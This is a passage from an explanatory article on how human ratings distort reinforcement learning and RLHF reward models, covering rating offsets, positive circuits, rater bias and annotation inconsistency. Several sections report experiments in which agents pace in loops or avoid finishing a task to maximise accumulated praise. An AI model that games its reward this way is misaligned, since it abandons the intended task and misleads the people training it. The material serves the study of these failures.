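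| 1 | −6, −2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3.6 | +3.4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

In the second round, half of the answers get a negative rating although none of them is bad. By the third, an answer that used to be among the best counts as a failure. A rater who follows the instruction exactly gives an average rating of 0 in every round, so the ratings show none of the improvement. The range-frequency effects described earlier also hide improvement, but only part of it.

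Balanced ratings are close to what a developer wants for some learning algorithms. A balanced rating is the value of an answer minus the average value of the current answers. The advantage is the value of an action minus the average value of the agent's actions in the same state. The two are equal if raters judge each action by its long-term results and balance their ratings over the agent's own actions in that state. Balancing therefore suits COACH, which treats feedback as the advantage, better than TAMER, which, according to *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), treats it as the value of an action.

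Real batches mix situations, though, which makes balanced ratings less like advantages. Suppose a rater sees three answers to an easy question, worth 7, 8 and 9, and three to a hard one, worth 1, 2 and 3. The overall average is 5, so the answers to the hard question get ratings from −4 to −2. The best of them gets −2, even though its advantage over the average answer to that question is +1. To get ratings closer to advantages, the developer would have to ask people to balance separately for each question, which means showing them several answers to each.

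Splitting ratings evenly around the midpoint moves them further from the advantage, because it puts zero at the median rather than the mean. In the first round, the answer worth 4 is 0.4 better than average, but raters have to put it below the midpoint.

Raters also eventually stop finding real differences between the answers. If ten answers are equally good, a rater who has to put five above the midpoint and five below will choose on trivial grounds or at random. Those ratings look as informative as the ones from the first round, but an agent trained on them learns noise.

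Developers can do the same subtraction by computer. *RLBFF* (2025) points out that when a language model's responses are nearly all good, subtracting the average reward can give most of them negative training updates. The original scores still exist afterwards, but when raters do the subtraction in their heads, nobody records how good they thought the answer was.

### Can people follow instructions about how to judge?

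A balance instruction is meant to change how people express their opinions without changing the opinions themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers can do this with pairwise comparisons. People learned a game in which a delivery vehicle drives across a grid. In the simplest case, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then watched pairs of short clips and chose one from each.

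There are two sensible ways to choose. One is to pick the clip with the higher score so far. The other is to pick the clip with the higher possible final score, which is the best total the vehicle could still reach from where it ends up. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, and another makes three moves toward it. The first has scored −2 and the second −3. If the first is now eight moves from the destination and the second is two, they can finish with at most 40 and 45 respectively. The second clip therefore has the higher possible final score, even though the first has the higher score so far.

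The researchers tried to steer people toward each rule, then compared how well the rule predicted their choices and a control group's. In the table, *p* is the probability of a shift at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect.

| Intervention | People per group | Toward score so far | Toward possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant numbers with each clip | 39 to 43 | Shift (*p* < 0.01) | Shift (*p* < 0.01) |
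| Teach people the rule, then test them in the same game | 10 | Shift (*p* < 0.01) | Shift (*p* < 0.01) |
| Teach people the rule, then test them in a different game | 10 | Shift (*p* < 0.01) | No meaningful difference |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift (*p* < 0.05) | Small shift, not significant |

Showing people the numbers worked even when nobody told them to use the information. It isn't practical in real training, because a developer who could calculate those numbers wouldn't need human judgements. Teaching people the rule is practical, and it worked well when they stayed in the same game.

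When people moved to a new game with a spaceship, only the simpler rule, which used the score so far, carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. On a 7-point scale, people who had learned to estimate the possible final score rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people who had learned to use the score so far. They also rated themselves worse at applying their rule (4.6 against 6.0). Another possible reason is that the control group already leaned toward the possible final score, which left less room for training to change people's choices.

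Changing the question had the weakest effect. Compared with a control group asked "Which path do you prefer?", people asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" judged slightly more by the score so far. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" didn't significantly shift people toward judging by the quality of the decisions. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to make people judge by results didn't significantly increase how much they did so, but it did make them judge significantly more by the quality of the decisions. A developer who rewords an instruction should check its effect, because the new wording may change something other than what was intended.

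People who had learned to choose by the score so far followed that rule, although their average agreement with it was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average for the other rule was 6.3. So people can probably follow an instruction to balance their ratings, even when it makes them mark down answers they like. But the resulting data won't necessarily be useful. The reward functions fitted to these people's choices were comparatively poor, although steering people toward a rule improved the reward functions in most of the other conditions, including several where only the question had changed.

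The *p*-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Apart from the first experiment, each group had nine or ten people who made about 50 choices each, and the tests treated every choice as independent. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants when they taught people a rule in the same game, and 33 of 60 when they changed the question, for poor understanding or inattention. Ordinary annotators might follow instructions less well than the people who remained.

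Preferences are also only a partial guide to ratings. A pairwise comparison has no midpoint or endpoints, so it can't show that both clips are poor, and raters have nothing to balance. The interventions changed which clip people considered better, but telling people to balance their ratings can change the numbers without changing the order of the clips.

Raters who must give as many high ratings as low ones also have to remember roughly what they have given so far and guess what is still to come, while raters comparing two clips can forget them after choosing. A rater who starts with twenty good clips might give some of them low ratings to stay balanced, or save all the low ratings for the end. Either way, a clip's rating would depend partly on when it appeared. If fatigue is why the harder rule failed in the second game, keeping a tally over hundreds of clips could fail in the same way.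 Showing all the clips at once would avoid the tally, but the rater would then be close to ranking them.

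## What happens when an agent is trained directly on raw ratings?

An agent trained to maximize the sum of raw ratings can learn never to finish its task. If ordinary steps are rated above zero, each extra step raises the total, and walking in circles can give a higher total than reaching the goal. The agent may instead get a higher total by failing quickly if ordinary steps are rated below zero.

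Both problems follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any agent that maximises a sum of ratings. The experiments that demonstrated them mostly date from 2012 to 2019 and used small simulated worlds. They are better evidence about how people give feedback than about how today's agents learn from it.

### Which distortions change the best policy?

The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A rater's gain multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If two policies have expected totals of 12 and 9, doubling every rating makes the totals 24 and 18, and the first policy is still better. Gain does matter if the developer adds the ratings to another reward, such as a penalty for using energy.

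An offset is more dangerous. Call one attempt at a task, from start to finish, an episode. In an episode of *T* steps, adding *k* to every reward adds this much to the total:

k + γk + … + γᵀ⁻¹k = k(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 1, adding a constant *k* to every reward raises the total for a *T*-step episode by *kT*. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the best one remains best. The same holds if the task never ends and γ is below 1, because every total then gains *k*/(1 − γ). But if the agent can affect when the episode ends, a positive offset favours policies that prolong it, and a negative offset favours policies that end it early.

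Suppose a rater scores every step of a delivery robot from 0 to 10 and gives neutral steps a 5. One policy delivers the parcel in four steps, each rated 8, for a total of 32. Another dawdles until a ten-step time limit and gets a 5 for each step, for a total of 50. Subtracting 5 from every rating changes the totals to 12 and 0, which ranks the policies correctly. But if the rater's neutral rating is 6, dawdling still earns +1 a step after the subtraction.

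A developer can avoid the problem by asking for one rating per attempt. Each episode then contains one rating, so an offset adds the same amount to every episode, as long as the agent doesn't discount. However, the agent loses information about which steps were good, and the problem can return. For example, the reward models of Metz and colleagues divide a clip's rating among its steps, so if raters score ten-step clips 2 points too high, the model will add an average of 0.2 to each step. At γ = 0.99, this adds 20 points to the return of an endless walk.

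### When the order is right but the policy is wrong

Adding the same number to every rating, or multiplying every rating by the same positive number, keeps equal steps equal. When a rater crowds good outcomes together at the top of the scale, equal steps in quality no longer produce equal steps in rating. This can change which policy has the highest expected reward, even if the rater puts every outcome in the right order.

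| Outcome | Felt value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 4 | 6 |
| Decent | 6 | 8 |
| Excellent | 10 | 9 |

A cautious policy always produces the decent outcome. A bold policy is excellent half the time and clumsy the other half. The rater would prefer the bold policy, because its average felt value is 7 and the cautious policy's is 6. But its average rating is only 7.5, compared with 8 for the cautious policy, so the agent learns to be cautious.

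This can happen without any randomness in the ratings. A plan with a clumsy first step and an excellent second one has a total felt value of 14, while a plan with two decent steps has 12, but their ratings add up to 15 and 16 respectively. No offset or gain can correct this, because the rater compressed the gap between decent and excellent from 4 to 1 but left the gap between clumsy and decent at 2.

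Crowding ratings at the bottom of the scale should have the reverse effect. If a dropped cup gets a 1 and a broken arm gets a 0, the agent has little reason to avoid a small risk of breaking its arm.

If each action always earns the same rating, the order of the ratings is enough for an agent that considers only the immediate reward (γ = 0), because it compares single ratings and never adds them up.

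### Positive circuits

Suppose an agent is one step from its goal. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode, while walking around a loop pays +1 a step forever. The loop is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

The loop is worth 20 when γ = 0.95, so the agent avoids the goal, but only 5 when γ = 0.8, so the agent finishes. The two options are equal at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 1 the loop is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

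A bounded scale limits how much a trainer can fix this by rating the goal higher. Suppose the goal earns the top rating on a 0-to-10 scale and each step of the loop earns a 5. The loop then earns more total discounted reward than the goal at any discount factor above 0.5. Programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set the discount factor below 0.9.

In 2012 Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started and earns more reward than punishment. Researchers had discussed such loops in programmed rewards in the 1990s, and Knox and Stone connected them to human trainers, who usually give more praise than punishment.

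Knox and Stone also noticed that earlier projects using human rewards had discounted the future unusually heavily. Most had used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, some of which Knox and Stone learned only by emailing the researchers. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value. TAMER discounted most heavily, with a factor of 0.

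### Do real trainers create these loops?

Knox and Stone first used feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car in an earlier TAMER study. The car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The researchers fitted a reward model to each person's feedback, then had a learning algorithm maximise the predicted reward at 15 discount factors.

At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit, the worst possible result, with all 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. Yet for every trainer, the car collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The algorithm was maximising the reward successfully, but the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. When Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

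These trainers had taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward. They might have given different feedback to one that also maximized future reward, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained agents with different discount factors from the start.

Forty-two trainers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and pressed a key more times to give stronger feedback. Each trainer trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

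Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. It was significantly lower at 0.9 (*p* = 0.03) and at 1 (*p* = 0.0006) than at 0, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. With only seven to ten trainers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Trainers adjusted their feedback to their agents. All ten who trained an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 gave more positive reward than negative, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more negative. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of positive to negative reward.

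This adjustment often wasn't enough. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who gave more punishment than praise, half had created one. A negative average rating doesn't prevent positive circuits, because the agent can still find the places where its trainer gave praise.

### Why not make every reward negative?

If a negative offset makes the reward for every step negative, the agent can't gain reward by going in loops. This works when success is the only way to end the episode, but the offset creates a new problem when the agent can also end it by failing.

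Suppose ordinary steps earn 5 out of 10, and a cautious developer subtracts 8 from every rating, so that each step costs 3. The goal is nine steps away and pays only 2, even if the trainer gives it a perfect 10. The robot can also drive off the table, which ends the episode at once and costs 5. Going to the goal earns

9 × (−3) + 2 = −25

An agent that doesn't discount will therefore drive off the table. To prevent this, the reward for reaching the goal would have to exceed 22, but the scale stops at 10. Only severe discounting, with γ below about 0.4 in this example, makes the agent head for the goal.

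In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reject all-negative rewards because the developer would have to know beforehand that every possible ending is good, and the trainer could no longer decide which endings are desirable.

### What if the task never ends?

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried changing the task instead of the ratings. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, so reaching the goal no longer stops it from collecting reward.

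The earlier loop shows why this helps. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal, which still gives a reward of 10 but now sends the agent back to the start. From there, the agent takes four ordinary steps, each earning +1, and a fifth that reaches the goal and earns another 10. At γ = 0.95, repeating this trip is worth about 60, while the loop is still worth 20. An offset now adds the same amount to both values. The agent should still choose the loop if the loop's steps earn a higher average rating than the steps of a whole trip to the goal, so this repair doesn't help when the trainer praises the wrong behaviour more.

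The researchers repeated the grid experiment with this change and 107 trainers. Success was lower at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for a task that never ends, but otherwise no longer depended on the discount factor. The agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time anyone had successfully trained such a far-sighted agent from human reward alone.

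The far-sighted agents also seemed to learn more about the goal itself. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of the 14 successful agents with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower discount factor. Some of the advantage in the off-route test may have come from how often the agents visited those cells during training, which may have varied with the discount factor.

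This success depended on a world small enough for the agent to update its estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times per step. In larger worlds, agents have to concentrate on places they can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested an agent that did this by simulating routes of up to 40 steps from its current position. It first reached the water after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every cell.

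They suspect that positive rewards caused the delay. Every place starts with an estimated value of 0, so a few positive ratings make familiar places look better than unknown ones. The agent then stays near where it started, where it gets more positive ratings and never learns how much reward the goal gives. An offset can therefore stop an agent from finding the best policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

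Raw ratings from 0 to 10 should make this worse, since even a poor step adds to a place's value. The same can happen at γ = 0, where an agent that has tried one action and received a 4 may never try the others because their predicted ratings are still 0. Knox and Stone suggest starting the estimates near the average reward, but didn't test this. They warn that if the starting values are too high, the agent will explore so long that its trainer gives up in frustration.

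In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water was. All 59 trainers had agents with γ = 0.99. With the thorough planner, which updated every cell, trainers did much better if the task continued after the pit or the water than if it ended there (*p* < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). When the task did end, trainers were more successful with the weaker planner than with the thorough one (*p* = 0.04). Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less able to find the positive circuits. If so, improving an agent's planning can make its behaviour worse when the ratings are flawed.

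### Do trainers mean their numbers as rewards?

Positive circuits look like a mistake if the trainer is offering the agent an incentive, but they make sense if the trainer is telling the agent which actions are correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues investigated which meaning people intend in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

Participants trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top into a house, without entering the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people saw every possible move once, each made by a different dog, and responded on a continuous slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with "doing nothing" at the midpoint. The instructions described the scale as balanced, so that equal distances from the midpoint were equally good or bad.

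Nearly all trainers created positive circuits, which are loops that bring the agent back to where it started with a net positive reward. Suppose a dog follows the path for three steps, cuts through the garden for two, and steps back out to where it began. A trainer who signals whether each move is right will praise the three steps along the path, punish the two into the garden, and praise the step out of it. With each step rated from −1 to +1, this six-step loop earned an average total of +1.20.

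Ho and colleagues also asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of praise and punishment to nothing. The answers and ratings of 36 of the 39 participants implied that they had created a loop that a dog would want to repeat.

The average rating was −0.03, not significantly different from 0. Positive circuits can therefore occur without a positive average, and centring these ratings would not have removed the circuits. Telling raters to balance their ratings might not have helped either, since the ratings were already balanced.

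Fifteen participants mostly signalled whether each move was correct. Another 16 responded mainly to where the dog ended up and praised any step onto the path, even a step backward. A dog can maximise praise from these 16 by pacing back and forth.

The slider's labels might have confused people because they mixed physical punishments, such as a shock, with messages, such as a scolding. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical responses, such as a tap or a treat, and gave another 40 a scale with only verbal responses. They found positive circuits in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group, so the type of label made no detectable difference.

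People may have meant their feedback as incentives and failed to foresee the loops. If so, we would expect them to change their feedback when a dog starts to exploit the loops. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six kinds of learner for ten simulated days. Four kinds tried to maximise the feedback, and two treated it as information about the correct behaviour.

All the learners became equally good at staying on the path, but only those that treated feedback as information regularly went into the house. The others kept collecting praise along the way. Their trainers didn't reduce the praise for the intermediate steps, and even gave slightly more to the learners that were best at planning how to collect it.

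All six kinds of reward-maximising learner eventually learned the task when simulated teachers rewarded only the final step into the house and punished wrong moves. Ho and colleagues found the same general pattern when the learners never acted at random, and when the pictures showed children instead of dogs. Training lasted at most 100 steps, though, and trainers might learn to remove the loops if they had more time or if someone explained the problem.

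### How a learner can treat praise as information

The successful learners in these experiments considered every policy the trainer might want to teach. For each one, they asked how likely the trainer would be to give the feedback they had seen:

probability of a policy, given the feedback ∝ prior probability × P(feedback₁ | policy) × P(feedback₂ | policy) × …

Praise for turning right on a tile raises the probability of every policy that turns right there. More praise raises that probability further, but it isn't a reward the learner can accumulate, so the learner has no incentive to go around again.

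However, the learner needs a good guess about how people give feedback. It must also compare many policies. Even the nine-tile grid allows 2,592, and the number grows quickly with the size of the world.

### Does feedback track advantage?

COACH assumes that feedback tracks an action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Its evidence comes from an experiment in which people first watched good, average or bad behaviour. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that their later feedback depended on which they had seen.

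Ho and colleagues' experiments offer another check, although that wasn't their purpose. The researchers had 41 people train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received, and then performed perfectly for seven days. If feedback equalled the advantage, correct steps should have earned about 0 by then, because a step the dog always takes is no better than its usual behaviour.

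Praise for the steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day on the scale from −1 to +1. After seven perfect days it was still about 0.43, and at that rate it would have taken another nine days to reach 0. People's feedback moved toward the advantage, but much more slowly than the advantage itself changed.

COACH can tolerate this particular error. In a common kind of policy, the push that feedback *f* gives to an action with probability *p* is proportional to

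f × (1 − p)

When the agent already takes an action 99% of the time, extra praise hardly changes anything. The agent also doesn't add up future praise, so it has no incentive to seek out loops. Undeserved praise does more harm when the action is unusual, because its probability p is low and 1 − p is large. The trainers who praised dogs for walking backward along the path would teach a COACH agent to walk backward more often.

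If the trainer responds to every action, an offset (a constant added to all the feedback) cancels out over many tries, because praise for one action lowers the probability of the others. Before it cancels, raw ratings from 0 to 10 reinforce almost everything the agent does, so the agent may settle on whatever it happens to try first. If the trainer often stays silent and the software counts silence as 0, the offset isn't constant and won't cancel even in the long run.

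*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks and allows only −1, 0 and +1 as feedback. This removes differences in gain but makes the neutral point decisive, since someone has to choose which ratings become 0. Timing also matters, because an agent trained with the wrong delay credits praise to the wrong action. The original COACH assumed that feedback arrived 0.2 seconds after the action, while the later version worked well with a delay of just over a second.

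COACH can go wrong even when the feedback is exactly the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* finds that the original algorithm can behave sub-optimally with feedback based on the target policy, the reward or the advantage. It introduces a variant, E-COACH, and proves that the variant converges for all three. This makes it less important to guess which one trainers have in mind, as long as they consistently base their feedback on one of them. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' study who praised every step along the path may not have done this.

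### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, as in TAMER | An offset or gain doesn't change the best policy, and praise can't pile up | The trainer has to guide every step, and the agent learns little about the goal |
| Task that continues after the goal | The agent can look far ahead despite an offset | It worked well only when the agent could update its whole world |
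| Feedback as advantage, as in COACH | The agent doesn't add up praise | Old ratings go out of date as the agent improves |
| Feedback as information about the target | Repeated praise is harmless | The learner needs a model of the trainer and a manageable set of possible policies |

Suppose a trainer praises every step along the path, so that a step in either direction earns 0.5, and entering the house earns 1. An agent with a short horizon has no reason to prefer forward to backward until it is next to the house. An agent that looks far ahead will pace back and forth if the task ends at the house and the discount factor γ is above 0.5. If the task restarts after the house, the same agent should enter as often as possible, because entering earns 1 and a step of pacing earns only 0.5. Looking far ahead can therefore make up for ratings that don't favor the right direction, as long as the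 task continues after the agent reaches the house.

Knox and Stone recommended short horizons for practical applications of their time and long ones for research. That advice predates much of modern reinforcement learning, and better exploration may have weakened the case for it. The arithmetic hasn't changed, so a developer who uses raw ratings at γ = 0.99 still has to check whether the agent can control when an episode ends.

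Direct follow-ups seem to be rare. In 2025 Eggers and colleagues proposed a version of TAMER that compares the trainer's feedback with a reward from the environment and lowers the trainer's score for praising bad actions. If the score drops below a threshold, the algorithm starts turning praise into punishment at random, and does so more often if the score stays low.

The new version of TAMER was tested against the ordinary one in a small grid game with three levels of positive feedback. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The new version did better but stayed below 0 for all ten episodes. When the feedback was ideal, the two performed identically. The test was brief, and the new method needs a reliable reward from the environment, which developers usually lack when they turn to human ratings. Its random flipping also punishes some good actions.

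Knox and Stone's car experiment suggests a way to look for positive circuits without such a reward. A developer can keep the reward model fixed, train agents at several discount factors, and count how often they finish the task. If the predicted reward rises while the agents finish less often, they are probably collecting positive reward instead of completing the task.

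## What do language-model reward models inherit from the ratings?

A language model usually gets one reward for a whole answer, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating rewarded actions. An offset that all raters share is also harmless, because it adds the same amount to every answer's reward. An offset becomes harmful when it correlates with a feature of the text. For example, if one system's answers mostly go to a generous rater, the reward model can learn to favour that system's style, and the language model then learns to write in that style.

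### Equal answers, unequal raters

Suppose systems X and Y write equally good answers. Rater A gives every answer 80 out of 100, and Rater B gives every answer 40. A rates 80% of X's answers and 20% of Y's, and B rates the rest. The averages are

X: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72

Y: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48

The 24-point gap comes entirely from who rated what. It equals the difference between the two raters (40 points) times the difference between the shares of each system's answers that A rated (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). Assigning answers to raters at random makes these shares equal on average, so the gap is zero on average. Any share works if it is the same for both systems. If A rated 80% of each system's answers, both systems would average 72.

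More data doesn't remove the gap. The table shows the expected gap and how much it would typically vary by chance.

| Ratings per system | A rates most of X's answers | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 ± 2.3 | 0 ± 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 24 ± 0.23 | 0 ± 0.28 |

With 10,000 ratings each, the developer is merely more certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

A reward model's input is normally only the prompt and the answer, not the name of the rater or system. If X's and Y's answers look alike, the model will predict about 60 for both. But if X writes in bullet points and Y in paragraphs, a model fitted by squared error will predict 72 for bullet points and 48 for paragraphs. A rating offset that depends on the prompt does less harm. If A rates all the medical answers and B all the recipes, the medical answers get higher scores, but training usually compares answers to the same prompt,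 so the difference cancels.

Converting the ratings into pairs solves the problem only if the same person rated both answers. Suppose the developer pairs each of X's answers with one of Y's and ignores who rated them. X wins by 80 to 40 in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs, Y wins in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the rest are ties. If the developer drops the ties, X wins 16 of every 17 pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model gives X's style a reward advantage of ln 16, or 2.77. If one person had rated both answers, every pair would have been a tie.

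### What training does with the difference

Developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out writing in X's style half the time, and the reward model gives that style its advantage of 2.77. With β = 1, the share of answers in X's style rises to 94%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 99.6%. The two styles were equally good, so a difference in generosity between two raters has nearly eliminated one of them. Training rarely reaches the exact solution, but it pushes in this direction.

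The same thing can happen when people compare answers directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement changes with their state, for example under prolonged stress. The reward model is then fitted to the average preference over all states. Suppose a rested rater picks a careful answer over a quick one 73% of the time, and a strained rater only 38%. If strained raters provide 10% of the labels, the careful answer wins 69.5% of the comparisons. If they provide 80%, it wins 45%, and the reward model learns to prefer the quick one. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, because the error is systematic.

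Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, without data of their own, that raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors. This would make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average rating is only as precise as that of about 9 independent raters. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who screen harmful content rather than people who rank chatbot answers.

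### How often do people contradict their own ratings?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the annotations behind RLHF don't reflect real preferences. They audited the PRISM dataset, whose participants scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

Few annotators rate the same item twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar two embeddings were, with 1 for a perfect match. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the changes in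 a person's scores.

| Dataset | Matched pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In most of the others, people gave different scores to different answers.

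Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. That figure probably comes from a broader count in the paper's appendix, where they use the same similarity threshold and classify 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs as inconsistent. The broader count seems to pair ratings by the similarity of their prompts alone. PRISM's participants scored up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, so many of those pairs would be answers from different models, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

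The strictest comparison required the same prompt, answer and model. It left 44 cases, in which scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. But they followed up only the inconsistent cases, so these figures don't show how often people gave identical answers similar scores.

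Even identical text can deserve different scores. PRISM's participants rated answers within a conversation, and a reply such as "You're welcome!" may seem better after a good exchange than after a bad one. They also saw some answers next to other models' answers, so a plain greeting could score lower beside a warmer greeting than beside a broken one. Range-frequency theory predicts this effect of neighboring answers even when every rater has a preference.

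The PluriHarms rate has a different problem. Its 673 matched pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of the seven differed in harmfulness. For example, they thought a request for students' personal details was worse than a question about how a school records grades. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings came from people who gave a higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

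The other three pairs of prompts are more informative, because the researchers judged them to be the same request in different words.

| Topic | Average for wording A | Average for wording B | People who moved by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

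Of the last two topics, the app led many people to change their rating a lot, but the changes went both ways and the average moved by only 1.1 points. A reward model fitted to the average rating would inherit almost none of these changes. For the reactor, the average fell by 14.9 points, so the model would learn to treat one wording as less dangerous.

Whether that would be wrong depends on whether the wordings match. The first reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged these equivalent. The two app prompts also differ, since one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other instead asks for detailed steps.

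To test the effect of wording more directly, the researchers asked fifteen people to rate both versions of two prompts from 1 to 100. The average rating changed by 17.7 points between versions, and the change was statistically significant for one prompt (*p* = 0.025). Yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, reportedly changed their ratings by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile because an average shift that large would normally involve many more people. The survey is also too small to provide strong evidence.

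Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average. Removing them would reverse the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For each topic, the researchers measured consistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings by the variance of random selections from all of that person's ratings. This doesn't test whether people repeat their ratings. Someone who gives every prompt on a topic 100 gets a ratio of 0 and counts as fully consistent. Someone who gives the mild prompts 40 and the severe ones 95 gets a higher ratio and a lower average. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from ratings clustered at the top of the scale, and filtering out less consistent annotators could remove people who draw careful distinctions. The researchers leave open whether this filter would improve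 a reward model.

### Does asking for the better answer hide the bad ones?

Annotators who compare answers are usually asked which is better. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that this wording makes reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers, which would matter most for safety training.

The suspicion comes from an experiment on ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text, and each vocabulary held about 128,000 to 256,000. The researchers then compared the scores with a dictionary that rates the emotional value of words from −5 to +5.

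Scores rose with emotional value, but more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and nine did when the question asked for the "best" thing. When it asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, and on average scores changed more steeply among negative words than among positive ones, though only five models showed this reversed pattern.

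The reversal is a reason to doubt the suspicion, because the same models, trained on the same comparisons, became more sensitive to negative words when the question asked for negative answers. A simpler explanation for the flat slope is that "headache" and "murder" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a good reward model need not score them very differently.

A perfectly consistent rater would rank two answers the same way whether asked which is better or which is worse. Real people may attend to different things depending on the question. Christian and colleagues cite research in which people asked which holiday they preferred tended to pick the one with more attractions and more drawbacks, and people asked which to cancel tended to pick the same one.

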